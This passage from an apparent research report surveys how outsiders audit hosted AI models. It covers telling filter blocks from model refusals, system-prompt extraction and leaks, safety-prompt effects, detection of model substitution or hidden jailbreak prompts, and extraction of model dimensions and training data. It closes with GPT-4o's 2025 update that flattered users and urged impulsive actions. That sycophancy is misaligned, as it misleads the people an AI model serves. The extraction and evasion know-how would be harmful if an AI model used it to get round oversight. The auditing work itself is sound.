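Noels and colleagues assume that errors and canned messages come from moderation rules around the model, while generated refusals come from the model's own training. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned messages, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely did. All the models generated refusals, most often YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral.

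An explicit moderation error is good evidence of a filter, because the provider's software labels the block. The stop reason "refusal" on Anthropic's API is a similar label. But the absence of errors is weak evidence that there is no filter, because a filter can return an ordinary-looking sentence or pass the request to a fallback model, whose refusal would then count as model-generated.

Repeated wording is less conclusive evidence of a moderation layer, since a model can learn a stock sentence in training and repeat it word for word. The classification also depends on how many repetitions the researchers require. Generated refusals are the hardest to interpret. Some of those in the study only said that the model did not know the person, which may have been true.

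The researchers also varied Gemini's safety settings, which Google lets developers change, and collected replies with most filters off and again with the default settings. Errors were far more frequent with the default settings, as one would expect if the filters caused them. However, the study lists a different version of Gemini for each setting, so part of the difference could come from the models.

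Other clues can supplement the wording. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) use status codes, response times and writing style to tell blocks from model refusals, with an F1 score of 0.98 (a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect). The two sources can therefore leave clearly different traces, but the method may be less accurate on an unfamiliar service, whose provider may add delays, rewrite messages or hide status codes.

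### DeepSeek with and without its service

The Chinese company DeepSeek runs its reasoning model R1 as a hosted service and has also published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can question R1 without the company's filters. DeepSeek's servers cannot be the cause of a refusal by the downloaded model. If only the hosted service refuses a question, the service must differ in some way from the tester's copy.

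In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with the copy that Amazon hosts. They put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to both versions and to six other systems. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers, and measured how far each system's answers were from the others'. A language model also graded the answers for evasion, refusal and slant.

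DeepSeek's own service stood out clearly on both measures, while Amazon's copy did not. The two were nearly indistinguishable on 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, so the difference was specific to China. The researchers found the same pattern at Meta, whose chatbot stood out on 50 questions about the company, while the open version of Llama 4, the model behind the chatbot, did not.

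These comparisons are strong evidence that systems with the same model name can behave differently, but much weaker evidence of a filter, because a system prompt or extra training that the company applied only to the hosted version could produce the same contrast. Arbabi and Kerschbaum list post-training and platform policies beside moderation as possible causes. Their scores also depend on the comparison group, which consisted mostly of Western models.

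Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1's downloadable weights also censor political questions, even when people run the model privately. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that trigger this behaviour in R1 but that three other models do not treat as unsafe. R1 skipped its reasoning in all of these cases, giving a template-like answer favourable to China in 97.3% of them and refusing in the other 2.7%. Someone who counts repeated phrases could easily attribute such replies to a filter, although the model can produce them without one.

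The two results are compatible. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that triggered censorship, so their total does not show how often R1 censors political questions in general. A few template answers from Amazon's copy might not have changed its score much across Arbabi and Kerschbaum's 100 questions. Amazon may also have run the model with settings that made such answers rarer.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, show how little a hosted service's replies reveal about whether a filter or the model withheld an answer. They asked R1, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on 646 topics covered by censored articles in China. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which almost certainly came from a filter. Eight returned an empty reply, which could have come from a filter or a technical fault. In 72 other cases, the reasoning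 discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of the prompt's key terms.

An input filter cannot have blocked those 72 requests, because the model reasoned about them. But the model may have learned not to answer them, or another part of the system may have replaced its answers. The moderation layer's share of the 84 suppressed answers could therefore range from 5%, if only the four errors came from filters, to 100%, if all the empty and off-topic replies did too.

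Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. Differences between the two answers can show what R1 left out, but not which part of the system was responsible. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censors far less than R1, so R1's own training could explain the differences.

DeepSeek probably uses both server-side filters and a model trained to refuse. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite replies in its official app. It also reports that other developers have reduced R1's political refusals by retraining the model or editing its weights, which would have achieved little if the filters had caused all the refusals. Researchers can separate the filters' effects from the model's when the weights are published. For models whose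 weights are secret, the paper calls the boundary "empirically opaque".

Outsiders can get a partial view of a closed system if the provider offers its moderation classifier as a separate product, as OpenAI does. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) regularly send Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues to this classifier. They also ask GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat the same passages. The systems flagged or refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of them. If the classifier flags a passage that GPT-5 repeats, their standards differ.

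This is as close as outsiders can come to testing a closed system's parts one at a time. But to explain a refusal in ChatGPT with these results, they would have to assume that the app runs the same classifier with the same thresholds, which they cannot check. They also cannot be sure that the replies they attribute to GPT-5 did not pass through another filter first.

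## What outsiders can learn about system prompts

A system prompt is part of the model's context, the text from which it produces its reply, so the prompt's contents can appear in the output. Outsiders see only the decisions of a moderation classifier, because it runs separately from the reply.

### How a hidden prompt gets out

Some services give the system prompt a higher priority than the user's message, while others join the two into one text, as *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes. Either way, the model has to receive the prompt in order to follow it, so the provider can only protect the prompt by training or instructing the model not to repeat it, or by filtering the replies. Microsoft's Bing Chat probably had a filter that stopped it from repeating its prompt word for word, according to *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023).

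Such a filter does not stop replies from reflecting the prompt. If a study app's prompt tells the model to write for teenagers and avoid medical advice, its answers will follow both instructions without quoting them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of working back from replies to prompts, using 500 artificial system prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. One earlier method reached an average cosine similarity (a measure of closeness in meaning, with a maximum of 1) of 0.91 with the real prompts. But none of the reconstructions matched exactly, and small differences can matter a lot in a safety rule. "Never discuss doses" and "never discuss doses without a warning" would probably score as very similar, even though the second rule allows the model to discuss doses if it includes a warning.

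### All 41 recovered, one word for word

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the system prompts of 41 commercially hosted models in January 2026. Only 12 of the models were closed, while 23 had public weights and six were community versions of open models. The recovery counted as successful for all 41, meaning that each had a consistency score of at least 0.7. The score is the average of two similarities, one between repeated attempts of the same kind and one between attempts of different kinds.

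The recoveries were less impressive than the success rate. Zheng and colleagues classed only one recovery, from xAI's Grok, as actual prompt text. They classed 29% as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% as weak because they contained little more than a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless.

When repeated attempts to extract a system prompt agree, the model probably isn't inventing a new answer each time, but it could still be repeating an invented one. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. Such a model could also give the same wrong answer about its instructions every time.

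Some of the models may not have had a hidden prompt to recover. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Developers who use it normally write the system prompt themselves, so a general description of helpfulness and harmlessness may only reflect the model's training. A useful control would be to run the same procedure on models known to have no system prompt and count how many reach 0.7.

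For a few systems, the researchers could compare the recovery with a reference text:

| System | Reference text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Prompt published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Text that others extracted from the program's files | 0.94 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool | Public source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool | Public source code | 0.67 |

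The researchers also gave four leading models prompts they had written themselves. The average similarity was 0.72 without any protection, 0.68 when the prompt told the model not to reveal it, and 0.59 when the prompt described the known attacks in detail. Instructions to keep a prompt secret therefore offer little protection, but an outsider who gets past them may recover only a loose paraphrase.

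### What would confirm a recovered prompt

Even an accurate recovery only describes what one user received at one time, so two recoveries can differ and both be right. Willison found, for example, that Claude's app appears to add blocks of text depending on the features in use. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how prompts build up in layers. The model's developer writes one, and the companies that build products on the model add their own. Each company usually sees only its own text, so even the makers of the study app may not know everything that precedes the student's question.

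How much a match proves depends on what the recovered text matches:

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts from one account agree | The model invents a new text each time | The model repeats the same invention; parts are missing |
| Different accounts agree on different days | The prompt is for one user group or was in use only briefly | The model repeats the same invention |
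| The text matches the app's program files | The model invented it | The provider's servers add more text |
| The text matches a prompt the provider published | The model invented the matching part | The rest is wrong; the published version is out of date |

A model's own assurances about its rules are unreliable because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, some system prompts tell the model to decline questions about those rules.

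### Mostly instructions for tools

Most public information about system prompts comes from collections of leaks. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four such collections in June and July 2026, which gave them 407 files from 62 companies, or 370 without near-duplicates. Anthropic had published 31 of the files. The others were leaks or reconstructions that the researchers could not verify, and 341 of the 407 had no near-duplicate in the corpus to corroborate them.

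These leaked prompts were mostly instructions for operating software, though people often read such prompts as statements of a company's values. A keyword-based program that sorted each paragraph by its main function put 58% of the words under tools and protocols, 12% under formatting, and 5% under safety policy. Among lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about tools and 56 about harmful content.

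These shares are rough. The program labeled 35 of 48 checked paragraphs correctly. It also gives each paragraph a single label, so a safety rule in the middle of a description of web search counts as tool text. But the errors would have to be very one-sided to account for a gap of more than ten to one.

For five Claude models, the researchers could compare a leaked prompt with the one Anthropic published. The last column shows the share of five-word sequences in the published prompt that also appear in the leaked file.

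| Model | Published prompt (words) | Leaked prompt (words) | Published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

On average, safety policy made up 34.5% of the published prompts but 8.9% of the leaked ones, because the leaked files contained much more text about tools. The leaked prompts still contained more safety text, about 1,800 words per prompt compared with about 1,060 in the published ones, based on multiplying the shares by the average lengths. If the leaks are accurate, Anthropic's published prompts may leave out some safety instructions along with the tool descriptions, although errors in the sorting could explain part of the difference.

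The overlap supports only the part of each leak that Anthropic had already published. An evaluator would most want to confirm the other 17,000 or so words, but there is nothing to compare them with. Whoever compiled a leaked file could also have copied the published text into it.

Patsakis and colleagues also tracked changes between releases. In Anthropic's published prompts for the Sonnet models, which run to around 3,000 words, an average update added about 840 words and removed about 480. A series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period appeared to change more than ten times as much, with about 15,000 words added or removed at each step. Some of that may be real change in the unpublished parts, but the people who leaked the prompts may also have had different features switched on or captured different amounts of text. The researchers therefore warn against treating a series of leaks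 as a history of the product.

### How much refusal depends on the prompt

Safety rules in a system prompt can have a large effect even if they take up few words. Researchers measure this effect by changing only the prompt while keeping the model and the requests fixed.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with 13 models and prompts that set eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. They wanted to know whether a prompt helps a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones or just makes it refuse more of everything. If H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe ones it refuses, and z converts a share into units of the normal distribution, then

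d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily. It averaged 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The prompts had less effect on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. For example, d′ was 2.46 with prompts to answer directly and 2.25 with prompts to rely on evidence. At a d′ of 2.35, a model with the average c for the refusing prompts would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones. With the average c for the answering prompts, it would refuse 73% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones.

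The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Partial η² measures how much variation one factor explains relative to the unexplained variation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For c, it was 0.94 for the model and 0.29 for the prompt's priority. For d′, it was 0.91 for the model and 0.08 for the prompt's priority. These differences partly reflect the range of the 13 models, from a small open model to GPT-6 Astra. The three commercial models also answered only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open ones.

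Other experiments also find that safety prompts help but do not replace training. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt reduced one model's compliance with harmful requests framed as logical appeals from 59.3% to 46.2%. With the safety prompt, the model still complied 19.0% of the time on average across many ways of rewording harmful requests, compared with 0.0% after fine-tuning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful aim the model had to piece together from a long text. A safety prompt made all three models tested safer but had mixed effects on how they handled harmless requests.

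### Do safety prompts barely register?

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how system prompts affect activations inside 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 questions, with and without each of 20 short system prompts, and compared the activations layer by layer. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity between its activations with and without the system prompt fell below 0.95.

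| Kind of prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format, such as bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Subject area, such as cardiology | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal, such as "You are an AI" | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. A prompt that told the model it had no restrictions affected the layers in almost the same pattern as the safety prompts (correlation 0.997). Yet a linear probe could identify the type of prompt from any layer. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and that this explains why such instructions are easy to get around.

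The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The 100 questions covered general facts, reasoning and creative writing, so they gave a safety prompt few chances to change the answers. Neither an instruction to refuse hacking requests nor permission to answer anything should change an answer about the capital of France, whereas a Shakespearean persona changes every answer. The small effect could therefore mean that safety prompts are weak, or that they correctly leave answers to harmless questions unchanged.

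The researchers also report that models with more changed layers varied their answers more between prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. But this correlation compares whole models across all 20 prompts and is based on similarity of wording, so it doesn't show whether refusals changed. Repeating the comparison with harmful requests and counting refusals would be a much better test. Since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts shift refusals, a small average change in the activations is not a good reason to ignore a safety prompt.

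### A hidden line about the user

System prompts can also affect how fairly a model treats people. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models from 2024 with 50 demographic groups. They identified the user's group in either the system prompt or the user's message, then asked the model to describe each group. For each described group, they measured the range of negative sentiment in its descriptions across user identities, then averaged these ranges.

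With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average range of sentiment scores was 0.335 larger when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, a big difference given that such scores normally run from 0 to 1. For example, the model described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message did. With GPT-4o-mini, the difference in average range was practically zero (−0.003).

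The paper attributes these differences to the position of the information, but the wording differed too. The user's message only stated the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could account for much of the difference, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of position. It does show that a couple of lines the user cannot see can change how a model describes other people.

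The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as allocating donor organs. The rankings again depended on where the identity appeared. In one organ scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients. A bias audit that uses a neutral system prompt could therefore miss a bias that appears only with a company's own prompt, so Neumann and colleagues want audits to include system prompts.

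### What an evaluator could do with the prompt

An evaluator who has the actual text of a system prompt can test its effects instead of guessing from replies. Suppose the study app's maker hands over its prompt, which includes a line forbidding medical topics. The evaluator should first check that the same model, given the full prompt through the API, behaves as the app does, because the app may use filters that the API does not. The evaluator can then ask the captopril question 100 times with the full prompt and another 100 times with the line deleted. If refusals fall from 60 to 5, the line causes most of them. If they stay at 60, something else is enough to cause them, such as the model's training or a classifier.

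Outsiders could not tell from a system prompt's text alone whether the model follows it. In Neumann and colleagues' experiment, some models, especially smaller ones, treated a system prompt's description of the user as a description of themselves and began answers with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition".

Outsiders can learn even less from a missing rule. Zheng and colleagues found an explicit ban on child sexual abuse material in only 20% of the 46 prompts they analysed, including five from Claude Code, though they suspect they missed some bans because the wording varied. Systems without a ban in the prompt may still block such material through training and filters.

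System prompts also go out of date. An evaluator who receives one from a provider should ask which users it applies to, when it took effect and how the provider will announce changes. Otherwise, the evaluator may not know when a new release replaces a rule they have just tested.

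## What outputs reveal about the served model and its training data

A provider can change the model behind a product, as well as its system prompt, without changing the product's name. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model refuses 97% of a set of weapons questions, and the provider later updates the weights or compresses the model to save money. The refusal rate may still be 97%, but nobody outside the company can know that without testing again.

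Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, compare AI models with ordinary software, where a security warning lists the affected versions and anyone can check which version they have. A model's name only directs a request to a service, and the provider can separately change the weights, prompts, filters and hardware behind it. They call a security claim "unbound" if nobody can later recover which configuration it was about. Even if such a claim was true of the system tested, it can be useless to a regulator a year later.

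Developers can ask for a dated version of a model, which is supposed to stay fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this using a code that OpenAI's API returned with each reply to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. The steadiest name, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the undated GPT-4.1 returned 223.

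These counts probably overstate how much the models changed. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, and moving a request to different hardware might change the code without changing the reply. OpenAI has also marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer API, so outsiders have to look for changes in the replies themselves.

### Ten replies in July, ten in October

Suppose the student sends the study app the captopril question ten times in July and gets eight answers, then sends it ten times in October and gets three. The app may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

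A permutation test can help the student decide whether the difference is due to chance. If nothing changed, the months attached to the 20 replies are arbitrary, so the student can shuffle the replies into two piles of ten and see how often the piles differ by five answers or more. There are 184,756 ways to pick the first pile, and 12,892 of them (7.0%) give a gap that large. Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5%, so the student cannot rule out chance. With 20 replies a month and the same proportions (16 answers and then 6), the p-value would be 0.4%.

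Most tests for silent changes follow this logic. They compare two sets of replies to the same prompts to assess whether both could have come from one distribution. They can measure much more about each reply than whether it was a refusal. A low p-value is evidence that something changed between July and October, but a new system prompt, a retrained filter or new weights could each produce it.

### One hundred prompts, one reply each

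The second collection does not have to come from an earlier date. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run an authentic copy and compare a company's service with it. Hosting companies have a motive to cheat, because a quantised model, whose weights the company has rounded to fewer bits, is cheaper to run. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for this situation:

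1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real user conversations, so that the audit looks like normal traffic, and sends each one to the service once.
2. The auditor's own copy answers every prompt 100 times. These 10,000 replies cost only computing time.
3. The auditor scores all the replies with the copy. At each token, the copy ranks every possible next token by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the reply actually contains, so a reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.
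4. For each prompt, the auditor calculates r, the share of the copy's replies that score lower than the service's reply, and breaks ties at random.
5. If the service runs the same model, its reply is like one more reply from the copy, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auditor therefore checks whether the 100 values of r are evenly spread.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value:

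ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, well above the threshold of roughly 0.46 for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the second case, the service keeps returning words to which the authentic model assigns low probability.

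Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a substitution. They averaged the power over every share of substituted replies, from none to all, because a dishonest provider might substitute only some. A useless test would score about 0.05, equal to its false-alarm rate, and a perfect test would score close to 1.

| What the provider serves instead | Average power |
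|---|---|
| The model rounded to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| The model rounded to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| The same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, whether harmful or harmless, within the first pass through the data. It outperformed the two tests the researchers compared it with when the provider swapped in a different model. The changes that matter most for safety are therefore among the easier ones to detect. But the jailbreak prompt did not change the weights, so a positive result does not show which part changed, even with an authentic copy.

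A significant difference between a served model's outputs and those of the authentic copy does not prove that a company is cheating. Outputs from Llama models on two commercial services differed significantly from the authentic copy's in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% for the same model on another type of chip. The services may have served a different model, or the right one with different software. A competing test flagged a Mistral model in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

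### Where the tests fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways to catch a dishonest provider and found that most failed when the change to the model was small. Their classifiers for telling a model's text from that of its 8-bit version were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy on entirely different models. The 8-bit result agrees with the near-zero power that Zhu and colleagues found at 8 bits.

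Other methods were also easy to defeat:

- A test that compares the distributions of whole replies lost its power when only 20% of the replies came from the substitute.
- When the researchers asked models for details such as their size or whether they were quantised, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded.
- With random word choice switched off, a local copy should give the same reply as the service. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.
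- A provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions can send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Auditors who miss a swap to an 8-bit model can probably still rely on their findings about common behaviour, because the two models are so hard to tell apart. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. This similarity is much weaker evidence about rare failures. A change that raised the rate of dangerous answers from one in a million to one in ten thousand would not show up in 100 ordinary prompts or in a benchmark score.

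Model substitution is also hard to detect because honest providers choose settings that change a model's replies, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by examining individual replies. A different setting tends to shift the whole batch of replies slightly, whereas partial substitution adds individual replies that remain very unusual for the claimed model. In the company's own evaluation, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and kept false alarms under control across a range of honest providers.

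### Without a trusted copy

Nobody outside the developer has an authentic copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, so an outsider cannot use any of these tests to check whether OpenAI serves the model it describes. There are two partial replacements.

The developer's official API can serve as the reference for testing companies that resell access to the model. *KBF* (2026) reports such a test on 16 services from eight model families. The test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with its own reference. Zero false alarms in 16 comparisons is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, which matters if the result is used to accuse a reseller publicly. The method also assumes that the official API serves the advertised model.

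An auditor can also compare a service's current outputs with its past ones. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of text such as sentiment, word categories and range of vocabulary. Five OpenAI models each wrote 4,400 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and the study tested whether the distribution of each feature differed between models. If an auditor tests 20 features at the 5% level, at least one will probably differ by chance, so the auditor can require a p-value below 0.25% (5% divided by 20) for each. These simple features were enough to tell the models apart. However, the models ranged from a very basic one to GPT-3.5, and an update to a single model may be much harder to detect.

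Token probabilities are far more sensitive to changes in the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its reply. These numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so they average them over several requests and run a permutation test on the averages. In experiments with open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

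The researchers followed 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. The rate of likely changes ranged from about 0.8 per service per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

A later method needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two first tokens, A and B, are almost exactly tied. If the model gives them the scores z_A and z_B, the probability of A compared with B is

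P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B)/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. When the two tokens' scores are equal, each appears half the time. If T is 0.001 and a tiny update raises A's score by 0.01, A appears 99.995% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, where A was already ahead by a full point, A would appear every time both before and after the update, so the outputs would not reveal the change.

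The monitor uses five such prompts and collects three replies to each. The three replies to a tied prompt will all match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The monitored services were mostly inexpensive, so this result is weak evidence about how often flagship models change.

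### An alarm without a cause

The methods in both monitoring papers are designed to detect changes from any source, so new server software can trigger an alarm even if the model still refuses the same requests.

For a safety auditor, the worse error is to miss a change. The letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a biology classifier, however strict the classifier is. If a monitor had sent Fable 5 prompts like this throughout August 2026, it would probably have detected nothing when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier. When such a monitor detects no change, that is evidence about the model and the software that runs it, but hardly any evidence about the filters around it. The monitor also tests only the account that sends the prompts, so it could miss stricter filtering of other users.

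To keep a finding about refusals up to date, an evaluator has to repeat some of the refusal questions. Each round would need roughly 190 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 97% to 90%. Repeating the questions could reveal a change in any part of the system that affects the answers, but the evaluator would not know which part had changed, and the provider might learn to recognise the questions.

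A provider could settle much of this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The hardware signs a record of the software and weights it loaded, so outsiders can check that these haven't changed without seeing them. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output when such a system handled 64 requests at once. The record covers only what runs inside the protected area, so a classifier on another server could still change unnoticed. Unlike sending prompts, this check also requires the provider's cooperation.

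### The width of a production model

Output scores could once reveal part of a model's architecture, as well as whether the model had changed. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to work out an exact dimension of several closed OpenAI models.

A language model computes a score for every possible next token. There may be 100,000 of these scores, but the last layer calculates them all from a much shorter list of numbers inside the model. Each score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with fixed weights. The length of the list is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

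Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Three prompts give these scores:

- first prompt: (3, 1, 4, 5)
- second prompt: (1, 2, 3, 0)
- third prompt: (2, −1, 1, 5)

The third list is the first minus the second. Every further list in this model will be a combination of the first two, because only two internal numbers vary from prompt to prompt. An outsider who collects enough lists can therefore count how many are independent. This number is the rank of the matrix of scores, and it equals the hidden dimension. Rounding errors make the count less exact, but it was within one of the true dimension for five of the six open models on which the researchers checked the method.

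OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of only the top few tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which was enough to reconstruct the complete list of scores. With OpenAI's permission, researchers found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for its ada model and 2,048 for babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered the weights of both models' last layers, up to a mathematical transformation that the outputs cannot determine. They found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

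OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted the option to adjust scores. In March 2025, OpenAI still returned up to 20 log probabilities per token, while Anthropic returned none. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used even this limited output, from a single request, to infer the number format of a model's scores. They found that OpenAI had moved from a 32-bit format in GPT-4 to a 16-bit one in GPT-4o.

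Little of this is of direct use to a safety auditor. The width is a clue to the model's size, and the number format to how the provider runs it, but neither indicates what the model refuses. However, a provider that stops returning log probabilities to protect its secrets also deprives auditors and other outsiders of their most sensitive way to detect unannounced changes.

### Training data in the replies

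Models can also repeat parts of their training text. Most research on this looks for exact or nearly exact copies, because its focus is private details and copyrighted books. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for post-training data.

Researchers studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers have published its training data, so they could check every match. They generated text from the 13-billion-parameter version and searched the 939,000 examples used in its instruction training for the closest one to each output. When they compared the texts character by character, they found almost no matches among 100,000 outputs. They found far more when they compared meanings, and they conservatively estimate that character comparison misses at least nine out of ten matches. In one case, the model reproduced a maths question with the same solution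 but different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.99 on similarity of meaning but only 0.70 on similarity of characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9.

The recovered data was also good enough to train on. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples and compared it with the same model trained on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Recovered data |
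|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following exact instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

These scores do not show how much the model had memorised, because new examples in the same style might train another model just as well. The matches are better evidence, although they depend on a similarity threshold the researchers chose by hand. The researchers also found exact copies of training questions in the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning, which surprised them because that kind of training does not directly teach a model to reproduce the questions.

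It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial systems. The method depends on control over the input format, which providers of closed models normally don't give users, and Barbero and colleagues did not test any closed models. An outsider who extracted similar text from a closed model would have no training set to compare it with, and so could not tell whether the text was memorized or newly generated.

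The training examples that a model reproduces are also not the ones an auditor most needs. A model is more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones appear often in its training data, but a developer or attacker trying to plant a secret loyalty might need only a few hundred unusual documents. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found such documents because it could search the training data itself. Failing to recover them from a model's outputs would be very weak evidence that the training data didn't contain them.

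Recovered training examples also leave most of the training process unknown, including which data the developer filtered out and how a reward model scored the answers. After instruction training, OLMo 2 was trained on another 378,000 examples based on preferences between answers. These would be the closest thing to a record of what its developers rewarded, but Barbero and colleagues' experiments on OLMo 2 covered only the instruction data.

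## Cases in which a hidden part changed and behaviour followed

Text recovered from a model's outputs does not include how the developer rewarded the model's answers or most of the provider's other choices. Occasionally, however, a developer changes one of these hidden parts, the system behaves differently, and the developer explains why. Outsiders can treat such a case as a natural experiment and compare the system before and after the change. The comparison works best if they know what changed and when, and if nothing else changed at the same time.

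### The thumbs-up in GPT-4o's reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind much of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it had not drawn attention to the update, and its release notes lacked detail. Users could see the flattery but had little information about its cause.

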